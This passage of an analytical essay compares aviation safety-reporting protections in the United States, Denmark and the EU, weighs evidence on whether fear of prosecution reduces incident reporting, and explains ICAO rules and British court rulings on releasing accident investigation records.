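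His figures overstated the damage. Congressman John Burton, who chaired the responsible subcommittee, found that about 28 per cent of the halted cases had lapsed because the FAA did not, or could not, ask NASA within the 45 days allowed whether a report existed. NASA staff checked about 3,300 FAA queries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175, and the waiver did not apply in 21 of those.

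The pilots' response showed how hard it is to explain the difference between the two protections. The president of the Air Line Pilots Association said that nobody would provide detailed information and then have the FAA build a case on it. Under Bond's plan, however, the FAA would never have seen the report. The compromise kept the waiver but limited it to people who filed a report and could prove they had.

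That change created a new problem, because an honest account of an event usually mentions other people. A controller who reports her own mistake may expose a pilot's, and the union leader John Leyden warned that controllers would become reluctant to write candidly. The Danish law addresses this by protecting each person who reports the same event. Under ATSAP, the committee can invite an employee named in someone else's report to file one too. The EU Regulation protects a report's author and also the people it mentions, except those who had a duty to report the event themselves and deliberately did not.

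### Deadlines and exceptions

A reporting deadline stops people from waiting to see whether anyone else noticed. It also excludes people who realise late that they should have reported, or who are too shaken to write on the day. ATSAP allows only 24 hours after the end of the duty day, or after the person becomes aware of a possible breach. A sister programme for engineers and support staff waives its deadline if the report is the only source of evidence. This seems sensible, because people gain no advantage by waiting if nobody else could have reported them.

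Exceptions to protection can depend on what the person did or on how the event turned out. All three systems exclude some kinds of conduct, though in different words, and where to draw the line on culpability is a separate problem. The American waiver and the Danish immunity also exclude accidents. Excluding accidents is easier to defend in public, and safety investigators will examine an accident anyway, but it makes protection partly a matter of luck. A controller's mistaken clearance would qualify for protection if the pilot stopped 100 metres short of the van, but not if he hit it.

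The EU Regulation makes no such exception for accidents when it protects staff from their employers. Its definition of just culture covers staff actions "commensurate with their experience and training" but not gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Under its preamble, an employer can punish staff on the basis of what they report only if it shows wilful misconduct, or a "manifest, severe and serious disregard with respect to an obvious risk" together with a profound failure of professional responsibility.

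Protection against the state is narrower. The preamble rules out proceedings for unpremeditated or inadvertent breaches that the authorities learn of only through a report, unless national criminal law provides otherwise. Civil claims remain possible, but member states may extend the protection to civil and criminal proceedings, so a designer has to read national law as well as the Regulation.

Immunity rarely rules out retraining or removal from duty. In Denmark an employer can still retrain controllers, limit the positions they work or withdraw their certification, as long as the purpose is not to punish. SKYbrary describes relieving people of their duties "in a dignified way". Safety sometimes requires this, but a controller who loses her job may feel punished whatever the purpose. ATSAP has stricter safeguards against disguised punishment. Managers may not put an employee on leave or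 stop her pay while the committee decides, and supervisors may not use their private notes on an accepted event to deny her a promotion or a pay rise.

### What reporters hear back

People who file reports and never hear what came of them may reasonably conclude that nobody reads them. NASA cannot write to individual reporters once it has returned their identification strips, so it publishes lessons from reports in a monthly bulletin, *Callback*. It also sends alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and others.

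One early alert followed two reports from pilots near Las Vegas. Controllers had directed both over high ground at 3,500 feet. One pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure.

Programmes that keep the reporter's name can reply to each reporter. The ATSAP committee must respond to every report. Naviair's investigators interview the controller in person and finish a written report within ten weeks. Most of these investigators still work as controllers, which makes it easier for colleagues to trust their judgement. The EU Regulation requires employers to regularly tell staff what they have done about reported events. If an employer finds a safety risk, it must send its first results to the authority within 30 days and its final results, in principle, within three months.

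Bond's regional directors unanimously said that ASRS had given them no significant data they did not already have, but airlines told Congress that it had improved their training. If users disagree that sharply about a system, its managers should also test its feedback by tracing a sample of reports to see what changed as a result.

### What the public sees

A reporting system can keep reporters' identities confidential and still publish information about hazards. Denmark exempted individual reports from its freedom of information law but published annual summaries with a short account of the action taken. The EU Regulation requires every member state to publish a safety review at least once a year, with trends and combined figures. Member states may also publish anonymised reports.

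Publication by someone other than the regulator can also bring to light evidence that contradicts the regulator. An aviation magazine quoted by Eisenbraun reported that a 1979 NASA study based on ASRS reports contradicted the FAA's projections of near-collisions in controlled airspace. If the FAA had held the only copy of the data, outsiders might never have learned of the disagreement.

The United States has recently made the safety information that companies share more confidential. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an exemption from freedom of information requests, which the FAA granted in October 2026, for safety reports, risk assessments and meeting records that industry members give to a joint safety team. The exemption can last indefinitely, but it does not cover possible crimes, falsification, reckless conduct or substance abuse. The FAA may still release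 combined or de-identified information. ASRS continues alongside the exemption.

A company, like an air traffic controller, may stay silent if it expects publicity, but the case for protecting it is different because it has lawyers and can influence the rules it works under. If a regulator publishes only national totals, passengers and journalists cannot tell whether one airport accounts for most of the runway incidents. Publishing the regulator's response to each type of hazard would let outsiders check its work without identifying anyone who reported.

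### One controller under three systems

The controller made two reportable mistakes, clearing the airliner by accident and leaving the marker off on purpose. The table applies if she reports both on time, the pilot reports her too, and the flight attendant's strained shoulder is not serious enough to make the event an accident. The American column applies only if she works for the FAA.

| | United States | Denmark under the 2001 law | EU Regulation |
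|---|---|---|---|
| Her deadline | 24 hours after her duty day for ATSAP; 10 days for ASRS | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Can her employer punish the wrong clearance? | No, if the ATSAP committee accepts her report | No, but it may retrain her or remove her from duty | Not on the basis of her report; its internal rules govern what it learns elsewhere |
| Can the state punish the wrong clearance? | Her report cannot support action against her credentials; ATSAP does not bind prosecutors | No | Possibly, because the pilot's report and the recordings also reveal it |
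| What about the marker? | ATSAP covers it unless she knowingly took a substantial and unjustifiable risk; ASRS does not protect deliberate acts | Probably protected, unless it counts as gross negligence | Her employer must show wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk; the state's promise covers only inadvertent breaches |
| What if the van driver had died? | No ASRS protection, and NASA would forward her report with her name | No immunity | The limits on her employer remain; national criminal law decides on prosecution |

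The Danish answers are somewhat uncertain. SKYbrary gives two lists of exceptions. Both include accidents, deliberate sabotage and negligence due to substance abuse, but only one includes gross negligence. Naviair understands gross negligence as a direct repudiation of duties, which hardly describes a controller who did what all her colleagues did. Denmark's 2003 paper defined a reportable occurrence as one that had not resulted in an "aircraft incident", whereas Naviair's list of reportable events included runway incursions. A near-collision as serious as hers might have been reportable under Naviair's list but not under the paper's definition.

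If she missed the ATSAP deadline, a report to ASRS could still protect her. The FAA may not discipline an employee for an inadvertent error if she can show that she reported it to NASA within 10 days. The five-year condition does not apply here. But this protection would cover only the clearance.

For the clearance, a bar on punishment helps her far more than a bar on using her report, because the pilot and the recordings have already revealed what she did. For the marker, a bar on use helps her more, because the recordings cannot explain why the whole tower had stopped using it. That explanation is the most useful thing she could report, but a rule that protects only inadvertent acts does not cover it. In the EU, authorities still may not use occurrence reports to attribute blame, but the promise not to bring proceedings does not cover a rule she knowingly broke.

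ATSAP's test is better suited to reports about unsafe local habits, because it depends on whether the controller knew she was creating a serious risk. A controller who followed a local habit without seeing the danger can safely describe the habit. However, the test also protects some people who should have seen the danger but did not.

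## Testing whether fear of punishment reduces reporting

The designers of reporting systems offer protection because they expect people who fear punishment not to report. A good test would change only the threat of punishment and compare the reports filed with an independent record of what happened. Real reforms and prosecutions rarely allow such a test. Most of the published evidence consists of report counts from before and after some change, often supplied by an organisation that wanted more protection for its staff.

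Such counts are hard to interpret because each one is a product of two numbers:

reports = events × share of events that people report

If 100 pairs of aircraft come too close in a year and controllers report 15 per cent of them, there are 15 reports. The number of reports would rise to 45 if controllers started reporting 45 per cent, or if 300 pairs came too close and controllers still reported 15 per cent.

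### Denmark: 15 reports become 980

In the first year of Denmark's protected system, air traffic controllers filed 980 reports, up from 15 the year before, according to the Global Aviation Information Network. Reported losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose only from 15 to between 40 and 50. All 15 earlier reports therefore seem to have concerned losses of separation, and about 95 per cent of the 980 concerned other things.

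The like-for-like increase is thus roughly threefold, which is unlikely to be due to chance. If the average had stayed at 15 a year, random variation would keep the count between 8 and 23 in about 19 years out of 20. But the baseline is only one year, and nobody published a radar count of losses of separation for either year.

The larger difficulty is that Denmark changed many things at once:

- The new law made reporting compulsory, confidential and largely free of punishment.
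- The system took in kinds of event that controllers had not reported before.
- Naviair, the controllers' employer, set up a department of six investigators and recording specialists, who replied to each reporter.
- Controllers received an electronic form, a letter from management and an extensive round of briefings.

Any of these could have raised the count. The new offence of failing to report is a particular problem for the usual interpretation of the Danish figures, because some controllers may have reported out of fear of punishment.

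Denmark told ICAO that pilots' reports also rose under the new system, by more than 75 per cent. Controllers' reports rose more, threefold, perhaps because pilots were already used to reporting. The aviation authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, about 69 per cent on flight operations and 24 per cent on air traffic. It gave no yearly totals from before the reform, so outsiders cannot check the rise in pilots' reports.

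### The Netherlands: a prosecution and half the reports

In the Schiphol case, the threat of punishment rose. In 2000 prosecutors took action against three controllers over the 1998 near-collision, and LVNL, the controllers' employer, later said that incident reports from controllers had dropped by half. "We are still suffering because of it," its head, Eric Kroese, told a workshop that Moxon covered. If reporting did fall, a prosecution that ended without a penalty was enough to cause it.

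This is the most direct evidence that prosecution makes people report less, but it is poorly documented. Neither Moxon nor Flight International, which repeated the figure in an editorial, gives the number of reports, the months compared or the types of incident. LVNL also had an interest in showing a fall, since the workshop was making the case for laws to protect controllers. If LVNL acted on its investigators' recommendations, controllers may have had somewhat fewer incidents to report, although that could hardly explain a fall of half.

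Erik Merckx, who headed safety enhancement at Eurocontrol, told Flight International that reporting had not fallen in the same way across Europe. This is weak evidence that the cause was Dutch rather than Europe-wide, and that a prosecution abroad did not deter controllers elsewhere from reporting. However, Eurocontrol's central reporting system was new at the time and might have missed a decline.

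### Near-miss immunity in the United States

American regulators have granted, withdrawn and narrowed protection several times since 1956, so the United States should be a good place to look for an effect on reporting.

| Period | Protection | What happened to reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–59 | Confidentiality, and a bar on using the report for discipline | Officials decided that new reports only repeated old ones |
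| 1968–71 | Immunity for everyone involved in a reported near miss | Industry witnesses later described a dramatic fall when it ended |
| 1975–76 | Waiver of discipline, with reports going to the FAA | Few or none arrived |
| 1976–79 | Waiver for everyone involved, with reports going to NASA | More than 5,000 a year |
| From mid-1979 | Waiver for the reporter only, and a bar on use written into regulation | About 445 a month in early 1981 |

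Before the first programme, some airlines had tried and failed to collect anonymous reports of near misses from pilots, who feared federal discipline, according to the official FAA chronology reproduced in Brown's *FAA History Lesson* (2008). The Civil Aeronautics Board, then the regulator, responded by promising not to use the reports against anyone, but kept the right to act on information from other sources. In the order that ended the programme, *Voluntary Pilot Report of Near Mid-Air ("Near-Miss") Collision* (1959), the FAA explained that further statistics would be "merely repetitious of existing data".

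In 1968 the FAA brought back immunity in a stronger form. Many incidents had gone unreported because people feared enforcement, according to its *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969), so the agency promised not to punish anyone involved in a reported near miss. It ended this promise on 31 December 1971 but still invited reports, and in *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) it told pilots to expect corrective action rather than discipline.

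The end of the immunity should be a decisive test, but accounts of it conflict. Eisenbraun relays testimony from a 1979 congressional hearing that the FAA revoked the immunity after about a year, that reports then "fell dramatically", and that the agency abandoned the programme because it was receiving so few. The FAA's circulars show that the immunity lasted four years. According to the chronology reprinted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), the agency ended the programme because later data had confirmed the findings from 1968 and it saw no need to continue. The witnesses were defending immunity for NASA's new system. Neither they nor the circulars gave yearly counts, so although reports may well have fallen, the size of the fall is unknown.

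The 1975 programme is more informative. According to AOPA's *Secret is safe*, the FAA had received no reports six months after the programme began. This is hard to reconcile with the tenfold rise under NASA, which implies that the FAA had received some, but in both accounts the FAA collected very little despite its waiver.

The waiver was narrowed in July 1979, but reporting does not seem to have fallen as a result. Eisenbraun puts the earlier rate at more than 5,000 reports a year, or about 420 a month, and a NASA chart that begins in 1981 starts at about 445 a month. The monthly figure later fell to about 316, but this may be because the government fired three-quarters of its controllers in August 1981. Controllers had written 44.5 per cent of the early reports.

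This null result is uncertain because each person now had to file separately to gain protection, so a steady number of reports could hide a fall in the number of events reported. Eisenbraun foresaw this problem in 1980. Still, the figures fit the view of William Reynard, who directed the system. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, he judged that a bar on using reports was essential, but that a system might conceivably succeed without a waiver of penalties.

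Reporting has since grown about 22-fold under much the same protections. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives an average of about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. Not every increase in reporting should therefore be credited to immunity. Easier filing and wider awareness probably explain much of this growth.

### Two prosecutions in health care

Two criminal cases against hospital staff persuaded many clinicians that it had become dangerous to be honest about mistakes. In England, six-year-old Jack Adcock died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary in 2011. A jury convicted the trainee paediatrician Hadiza Bawa-Garba of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015, and she received a suspended prison sentence. The High Court struck her off the medical register in January 2018, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in August.

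In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, meant to give 75-year-old Charlene Murphey a sedative but took a paralysing drug from an electronic cabinet instead, and Murphey died. Vaught promptly acknowledged the mistake. A jury convicted her in March 2022 of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

Both cases led to predictions that clinicians would become less open about their mistakes. British doctors said they would stop writing frank reflections on their errors, which trainees must record as part of their education. The American Nurses Association warned that criminalising errors could discourage reporting. These intentions and forecasts may not match what people later do. People who are angry about a verdict may overstate how much they will change, and a doctor who means to stay silent may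 still report an error that a colleague has seen. Someone who promises to be open may also say nothing after making a mistake.

The British reaction also rested partly on a misunderstanding. Many doctors believed that prosecutors had used Bawa-Garba's written reflections against her at trial, but her defence organisation stated that the jury never saw her training portfolio. American pilots had similarly misread the FAA's plans in 1979. If fear does reduce reporting, it depends on what staff believe about the rules, so a correct rule will do little good if nobody understands it.

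National totals of hospital incident reports are a poor measure of either case's effect. Nurses write most of the reports, many of them about falls and other events that staff record routinely, so a sharp drop among junior doctors might not show in the total. A better test of the Vaught case would compare reports of medication errors with reports of falls, and reports in Tennessee with those in neighbouring states, before and after her arrest and her conviction. A useful test of the Bawa-Garba case would compare reports by trainee doctors with those by other staff in the same hospitals.

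### Other reasons for silence

When researchers ask staff why they don't report incidents, they hear more ordinary reasons as well as fear of prosecution. For *Attitudes and Barriers to Incident Reporting* (2006), Evans and colleagues surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses at six South Australian hospitals. The most common barrier was a lack of feedback on reports, which 58 per cent of the doctors and 62 per cent of the nurses agreed put them off. The survey measured opinions rather than actual reporting, and people may find it easier to complain about feedback than to admit to fear. Still, offering immunity without giving feedback would not address the barrier staff cited most often.

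*Drawing the Line*, Hudson's paper for the Dutch parliament, adds embarrassment, the power of senior colleagues and a sense of futility to the reasons people don't report. Professionals dislike admitting that they fell short of their own standards, and a prosecutor's promises don't change that. Hudson cites Trommelen's 1990 study of a petrochemical company, in which the near misses that staff reported were caused more often by faulty equipment, and less often by organisational problems, than the accidents were. This was apparently because staff thought management could fix the equipment but saw no point in reporting other problems.

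Workload also affects reporting, because a report takes time at the end of a shift. Uncertainty about whether an event is serious enough to report has an effect too. The FAA lists awareness of the system, motivation and perceived severity among the influences on who submits reports to NASA.

Fear of an employer is also different from fear of a court. Staff are far more likely to be suspended or given a bad reference than to face a criminal charge. Flight International quotes the head of the controllers' federation blaming incomplete data on "fear of reprisal", a phrase that covers both fears. A law that restrains prosecutors would not stop employers from punishing staff, so designers of reporting systems need to know which kind of reprisal their staff fear.

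In some systems, fear of punishment can even increase reporting. An American pilot who has broken a rule by accident can protect their licence by writing to NASA, and the FAA acknowledges that some people report to reduce their culpability. This incentive would disappear if the FAA stopped punishing pilots. But it cannot explain all reports to NASA, because about 42 per cent of them have nothing to do with infractions, according to AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality*.

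### How many events go unreported

Automatic detection gives a rough measure of how many incidents go unreported. In 2012 the FAA began to record every breach of its separation rules by computer instead of relying on controllers and pilots to report them. The annual total doubled to 4,394 (Bellamy, 2013, *Incidents of Airplanes Flying Too Close Together Doubled in 2012*). If the true number of breaches had not changed, people had been reporting only about half of them.

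The FAA attributed the rise to better counting, but AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses* notes that congressional auditors and the department's own inspector general had doubts, because error rates had also risen at centres that already used computers. Even if the FAA was right, the missing half would include breaches too small for anyone to notice. Computer records can show how much people leave out, but not whether they were afraid, busy or unaware.

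Estimates without such a record vary widely. Paul Wilson of Eurocontrol told Flight International he believed that probably more than ten incidents went unreported for every one that a controller reported. NASA interviewed about 25,000 pilots under a promise of anonymity. According to SmarterTravel's summary of an Associated Press story, near-collisions turned out to be far more frequent than officials had recognised. Interviews remove the threat of punishment, but they also remove the need to remember to report and the effort of filling in a form.

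Confidential channels seem to attract more reports than official ones. According to Time's *NASA advises pilots*, NASA received 2,856 reports of near-collisions from pilots between July 1976 and November 1978, or nearly 1,200 a year. The federal table *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard* gives the FAA's count for 1980 as 568. The comparison is rough because the years differ and two pilots can report the same event.

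The FAA's count was also unreliable for a reason unrelated to pilots' fears. After the controllers' strike of 1981, the agency cited a decline in near-miss reports as a sign that flying was still safe. A consumer group then obtained the raw field reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found many that the agency had never added to its national database. In *Aviation Safety*, a report for Congress, Moore (1987) gives corrected totals of 475 instead of 286 for 1983, and 589 instead of 299 for 1984. Poor record-keeping produced a gap as large as the one that LVNL blamed on a prosecution.

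### What a rise in reports means

Reports can increase even as safety improves. Suppose an airport has 100 runway incidents in a year and staff report 20 per cent of them. The airport then improves its runway markings and its treatment of staff. The next year it has 60 incidents and staff report 60 per cent. Reports have risen from 20 to 36, while incidents have fallen by 40 per cent. A journalist who saw only the reports would conclude that the airport had become more dangerous, and a manager who rewarded low report counts would penalise staff for the improvement.

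In a 1996 study, the organisational psychologist Amy Edmondson compared eight nursing units in two hospitals and found more recorded medication errors in the units whose nurses rated their managers and teamwork highly. She attributed this to nurses in those units feeling freer to discuss mistakes. The result is fragile because the sample was only eight units, but it is based on recorded errors as well as opinions, and it suggests that immediate managers influence whether nurses stay silent about mistakes.

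More reports don't prove greater safety either. The additional reports may be trivial, duplicated or defensive, or the danger may have grown. Moore noted that near-miss reports rose along with air traffic in the 1980s. Those counts relied on pilots' judgment of what was a near miss, with no minimum distance, which is one reason GAO, in *Near Mid-Air Collisions* (1989), considered them a limited guide to system-wide safety.

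Researchers disagree about whether near-miss reports track collisions. The FAA saw no statistical correlation, and 1985 had 24 mid-air collisions, the second-lowest total in 20 years, even though near-miss reports had risen sharply. But an FAA study by Higgins of the busy airspace around airports found a strong relationship, which Higgins described as the first to be found. Both findings could be right if reports are informative where controllers watch most of the traffic but not elsewhere.

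In 1968, under full immunity, most of the hazardous near misses that pilots reported were in congested airspace near large airports. According to the chronology in Get the Flick, most of that year's 38 collisions happened in uncongested airspace at or near airports without air traffic control. A regulator guided by the reports would have focused on the wrong airports for preventing most of that year's collisions, though perhaps the right ones for preventing a collision between airliners.

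Severe events are a better guide than totals because people have less discretion about reporting them. The NTSB paid particular attention to critical near misses involving commercial aircraft, which rose from 36 in 1985 to 48 in 1986. It cited them among its reasons for asking the FAA to reduce traffic the following summer.

### From missing reports to accidents

In particular cases, investigators have missed important lessons because people did not report mistakes. In October 2000 a Singapore Airlines jet took off from the wrong runway at Taipei and crashed, killing 83 people. Hudson writes that other crews had confused the same runways, once on the previous evening, but nobody had told the airport. If those crews had reported it, somebody could have closed off or marked the runway. Hudson does not suggest that fear kept them quiet. They may simply have corrected the mistake and flown on.

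Safety lessons can also be lost after people report them. According to AOPA, United Airlines told the FAA about its own crew's narrow escape before the crash of TWA Flight 514, but the agency said it did not know what to do with the information. Immunity would not have helped, because the failure was in how the FAA handled the warning.

The harm done by a fall in reporting depends on which reports are lost. The regulators who closed the near-miss programmes in 1959 and 1971 both argued that additional reports confirmed what they already knew. That is plausible for a common hazard, since the five-hundredth account of the same confusing junction adds little. The first account of a new hazard can be more useful than all the others, and it often comes from someone who has to admit an unusual mistake. A prosecution that halved the number of routine reports might do less harm than one that deterred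 a handful of candid ones. Denmark's new reports did reveal many potential runway incursions, and the authority and the service providers acted on them.

No comparable evidence connects reporting rates with accident rates. Fatal airline accidents are too rare for a single country's data to provide it. Danish controllers handled about 550,000 instrument flights a year when the new system began. If one flight in five million ended in a fatal accident, Denmark could expect one about every nine years, and researchers would need well over a century of data to show that better reporting had halved the risk. Hudson also finds no evidence that the threat of criminal proceedings makes aviation professionals more careful.

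### Grading the chain and designing better studies

In the grades below, "moderate" means that measured behaviour changed as expected, but something else could have caused the change. "Weak" means that the evidence is mainly single cases, opinion or counts that nobody can check.

| Link | Grade | Reason | Study that would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment reduces reporting | Moderate | Reports rose with protection in Denmark, but so much else changed; the 1979 narrowing in the United States had no visible effect | Introduce protection at different sites in random order, with the same forms and feedback everywhere |
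| Prosecuting one person silences others | Weak | LVNL's halving is direct evidence, but it lacks published counts | Compare reports with automatic records before and after a prosecution, at home and abroad |
| Missing reports mean missing lessons | Moderate that it happens; weak on how often | Taipei is a clear case, but many reports repeat known hazards | Have reviewers trace a random sample of reports to see which revealed something new and led to a change |
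| Missing lessons cause more accidents | Weak | Individual crashes fit the pattern; accident rates cannot test it | Follow automatically recorded precursors, such as runway incursions, after hazards are reported or missed |

The study of prosecutions is the most practical because it needs no experiment. Suppose controllers in two countries each report 60 per cent of the losses of separation that radar detects. One country then prosecutes a controller. A year later, controllers report 35 per cent in that country and 55 per cent in the other. Reporting has fallen by 25 percentage points in the first country and 5 in the second, so the best estimate of the prosecution's effect is a 20-point drop. This estimate assumes that nothing else changed in only one of the countries, which researchers could check by looking at several earlier years. They could then interview controllers to find out whether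 they had feared the court, their employer or neither.

Such a study would also have to separate events that a colleague or a machine was bound to notice from events that only the person involved knew about. In the invented near-collision, the pilot would have reported the wrong clearance whatever the controller did. If fear has an effect, it should appear first in reports about the unused marker, which only the controller knew about. If an airport's display system logs when controllers use the marker, the airport could compare how often they left it off with how often anyone reported it.

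## Deciding which investigation records a court may use

If the controller tells safety investigators why the whole tower had stopped using the runway marker, she helps them fix the display, but she may also help a prosecutor prove that she knowingly broke a rule. Standard 5.12 of Annex 13 therefore bars states from releasing the most sensitive investigation records for any purpose except investigating accidents and incidents. But a state's designated authority may release a record if it decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to this and future investigations. ICAO calls this decision the balancing test.

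### The protected records

In a case about a fatal crash at the Shoreham air show, the High Court (2022) quoted standard 5.12 from the 2020 edition of the Annex. The standard protects cockpit voice recordings, cockpit video and transcripts of either, whoever holds them. It protects six other kinds of record only while the investigation authority has custody or control of them:

- statements that investigators took from witnesses
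- communications between people involved in operating the aircraft
- medical or private information about people involved in the event
- recordings from air traffic control units, and their transcripts
- the investigators' analysis and opinions
- the draft final report

Because of the custody condition, the standard covers the investigators' copy of a tower recording but not the tower's original. States must direct requests for a record to its original source where there is one, and ICAO recommends that investigators keep only copies where possible. Police who want the recording of the controller's clearance should therefore ask the tower. The investigators are the only source for their interview with her, but the police can interview her themselves.

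Many other records fall outside the standard, including weather reports, maintenance documents, flight data such as speed and height, and radio messages that anyone could have heard. ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (Doc 10053, 2016) explains that protection is only for sensitive records whose use elsewhere could make such information harder to obtain in future. National law can go further. Regulation 996/2010 also restricts the use of flight data, and it covers investigators' notes and any record that reveals who gave evidence. In the United Kingdom, an investigator who knowingly releases a protected record without a court order commits an offence.

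### What changed after 2010

The 2010 wording, which the High Court quoted in *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport & Anor* (2016), put all protected records in a single list. ICAO's council adopted the current structure in February 2016.

| | 2010 wording | 2016 wording, as in the 2020 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The "appropriate authority for the administration of justice" | One or more competent authorities that the state designates |
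| What needs permission? | Disclosure | Disclosure or use |
| How does it treat cockpit recordings? | Like the other records | It protects them whoever holds them, and states must prevent publication of the sound and images |
| Does it protect draft final reports? | They are not on the list | Yes |
| Where should requests go? | No rule | To the original source, where available |
| How should the authority weigh the interests? | Non-binding legal guidance in an attachment | A threshold and nine factors in Appendix 2, which has the same status as the standards |

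Appendix 2 gives the decision-maker a procedure for investigation records, whereas the attachment in ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2010) dealt with safety data in general. The change of decision-maker also filled a gap, because the old wording suited courts but not requests from a regulator or journalist outside any legal case.

Both versions literally weigh "disclosure" against the harm. Regulation 996/2010 is clearer because it requires the benefits of disclosure to outweigh the harm.

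### The balancing test step by step

ICAO's manual divides the test into six steps. Suppose that police investigating the near-collision ask for the controller's interview with the safety investigators.

1. **Identify the competing public interest.** For the police it is the administration of justice. A newspaper might rely on freedom of information, and a regulator on safety, but public curiosity generally does not count. The type of interest helps to determine who decides. A court will usually rule on evidence for a trial, while an administrative body might handle a newspaper's request. An investigation authority can rule on a regulator's request if it is independent of the regulator.
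2. **Confirm that the record is protected.** The interview is, because the investigators took it and hold it.
3. **Look for another source.** The police can question the controller themselves and get the radio recording from the tower.
4. **Check that an important disputed fact depends on the record.** In any criminal, civil, administrative or disciplinary case, the authority must be satisfied that the case cannot settle a "material fact in question" without it. The radio recording proves the wrong clearance, so the interview is unnecessary for that. But it might be the only evidence of whether she saw any danger in leaving the marker off.
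5. **Weigh the interests.** The authority sets the value of the record to the case against the chance that people will cooperate less with investigators.
6. **Record the reasons.** Later decision-makers can then refer to them, and ICAO keeps a public database of decisions.

Appendix 2 lists nine factors for the fifth step. Four concern the record and the request: why someone created the record, how sensitive it is, what the requester wants to do with it, and whether disclosure would harm anyone's rights or interests. Three others can reduce the harm: consent from the person concerned, safeguards against further disclosure, and the removal of names. The remaining two can favour release: an urgent need to prevent a serious risk to health or life, and a reasonable indication in the record of gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent.

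ICAO gives these factors no fixed weights, and two parts of the test work against a candid witness. The fourth step allows the release only of evidence that the court cannot do without. In an interview, that is the information only the witness could have revealed, which is also the information investigators most need people to keep giving them. The factor on gross negligence makes an admission of serious fault a reason to release the interview, so the controller weakens her own protection if she admits that she knew the missing marker was dangerous.

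### The stricter rule on cockpit sound and images

A court can let police or lawyers use a cockpit recording, but standard 5.12.5 requires states to keep the sound and images from the public. The High Court treats this ban as absolute and does not weigh it against other interests. Relevant parts of a transcript may still appear in the final report.

This rule protects privacy as much as safety. Cockpit recorders capture everything people say at work, sometimes including their last words. States can prevent publication by law, by closed hearings and court orders, or by encrypting or overwriting a recording before returning the recorder to its owner.

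In 1964 the FAA became the first national authority to require cockpit voice recorders. It promised not to use the recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences, but noted that it could not bind the courts. Congress later barred the NTSB from releasing the audio, and required courts to prohibit publication of any recording they allow to be used in a case.

### Sumburgh: a recorder that crews must carry

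In August 2013 a Super Puma helicopter with 18 people on board crashed into the sea near Sumburgh in Shetland, killing four passengers. The Lord Advocate, who heads Scotland's prosecution service and its investigation of deaths, asked for the combined voice and flight data recorder. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), the British safety investigators, refused to release it without a court order. The two pilots and the pilots' union BALPA opposed the request in court.

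Lord Jones granted access to the recorder in the Court of Session's *Frank Mulholland QC, The Lord Advocate* (2015). The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) had found no evidence of a technical fault, so the police wanted an expert opinion on how the crew had flown. Specialists at the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the British regulator, could not give a useful opinion without the recorder.

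The AAIB's chief inspector had warned that pilots might disable their recorders if courts routinely released the contents. Lord Jones found this unlikely, because disabling a mandatory recorder is a crime. He called the chief inspector's evidence about pilots in the early 1970s "unimpressive". He also did not expect releases to become routine. Scotland had had four other fatal accidents in 20 years involving aircraft with such recorders, and prosecutors had not asked for any of the recordings.

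He concluded that disclosure would do no harm to this or any future investigation, so there was nothing to weigh against its benefits. To limit the risk, his order still had the CAA and other qualified experts analyse the recordings in confidence, and required prosecutors to cut irrelevant private conversation before using the voice recording in a trial or inquiry.

### Shoreham: one request, several answers

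In August 2015 a Hawker Hunter jet crashed onto a road during the Shoreham air show in Sussex, killing eleven people. The pilot, Andrew Hill, survived. Sussex Police applied to the High Court for several kinds of AAIB record, apparently the first such application in England and Wales. The judges ruled on each kind separately.

| Record | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hill's statements to the AAIB | Refused | Disclosure would discourage candour and be unfair, and the police could interview him |
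| Film from cameras in the cockpit | Released | It showed the flight as it happened, and disclosure was unlikely to stop pilots filming |
| Speed calculations | Police withdrew the request | The police could do their own, and the AAIB would publish its version |
| Health and Safety Laboratory report | Police withdrew the request | The police could investigate the matter themselves |
| Reports of test flights by a specialist pilot | Refused | The judges gave their reasons in a confidential annex |
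| Engineering reports on the aircraft's condition | Refused | The judges gave their reasons in a confidential annex |

Mr Justice Singh, with whom the Lord Chief Justice agreed, thought it "almost inconceivable" that a court could properly release statements made to the AAIB. His first reason was that disclosure would deter people from answering frankly. His second was that AAIB inspectors can compel answers, and it is not clear that they routinely warn people, as police must warn suspects, that a court may hear what they say. The second reason is more secure because it would apply even if disclosure deterred no one.

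The film was different because Hill had installed the cameras for leisure and private commercial purposes, and apparently intended some of the footage for broadcast. Singh doubted that pilots who film for such reasons would stop because police might later see the footage.

The High Court allowed the police to share the film only with their experts, prosecutors and the defence, and ordered them to return it after any criminal case. But nobody sought permission to use the film at Hill's trial for manslaughter until the trial had begun, so Mr Justice Edis had to make a series of urgent rulings in early 2019. The jury acquitted Hill that March. The police returned the film but kept copies, and the chief constable later accepted that this was a serious breach of the order. If a court relies on safeguards to justify disclosure, someone needs to check that people follow them.

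### Requests from coroners

On the day it decided the police application, the High Court also decided a case about a helicopter crash that had killed four men. The Norfolk coroner had ordered disclosure of the cockpit recorder or a full transcript, and imposed fines when she received neither. The UK Inquest Law Blog's *There is no public interest in having unnecessary duplication of Investigations* explains that the dispute was about the scope of a coroner's statutory power to demand documents. According to the New Law Journal's *Coroner* (2016), the judges ruled that only the High Court could order this disclosure and quashed the coroner's notices and fines.

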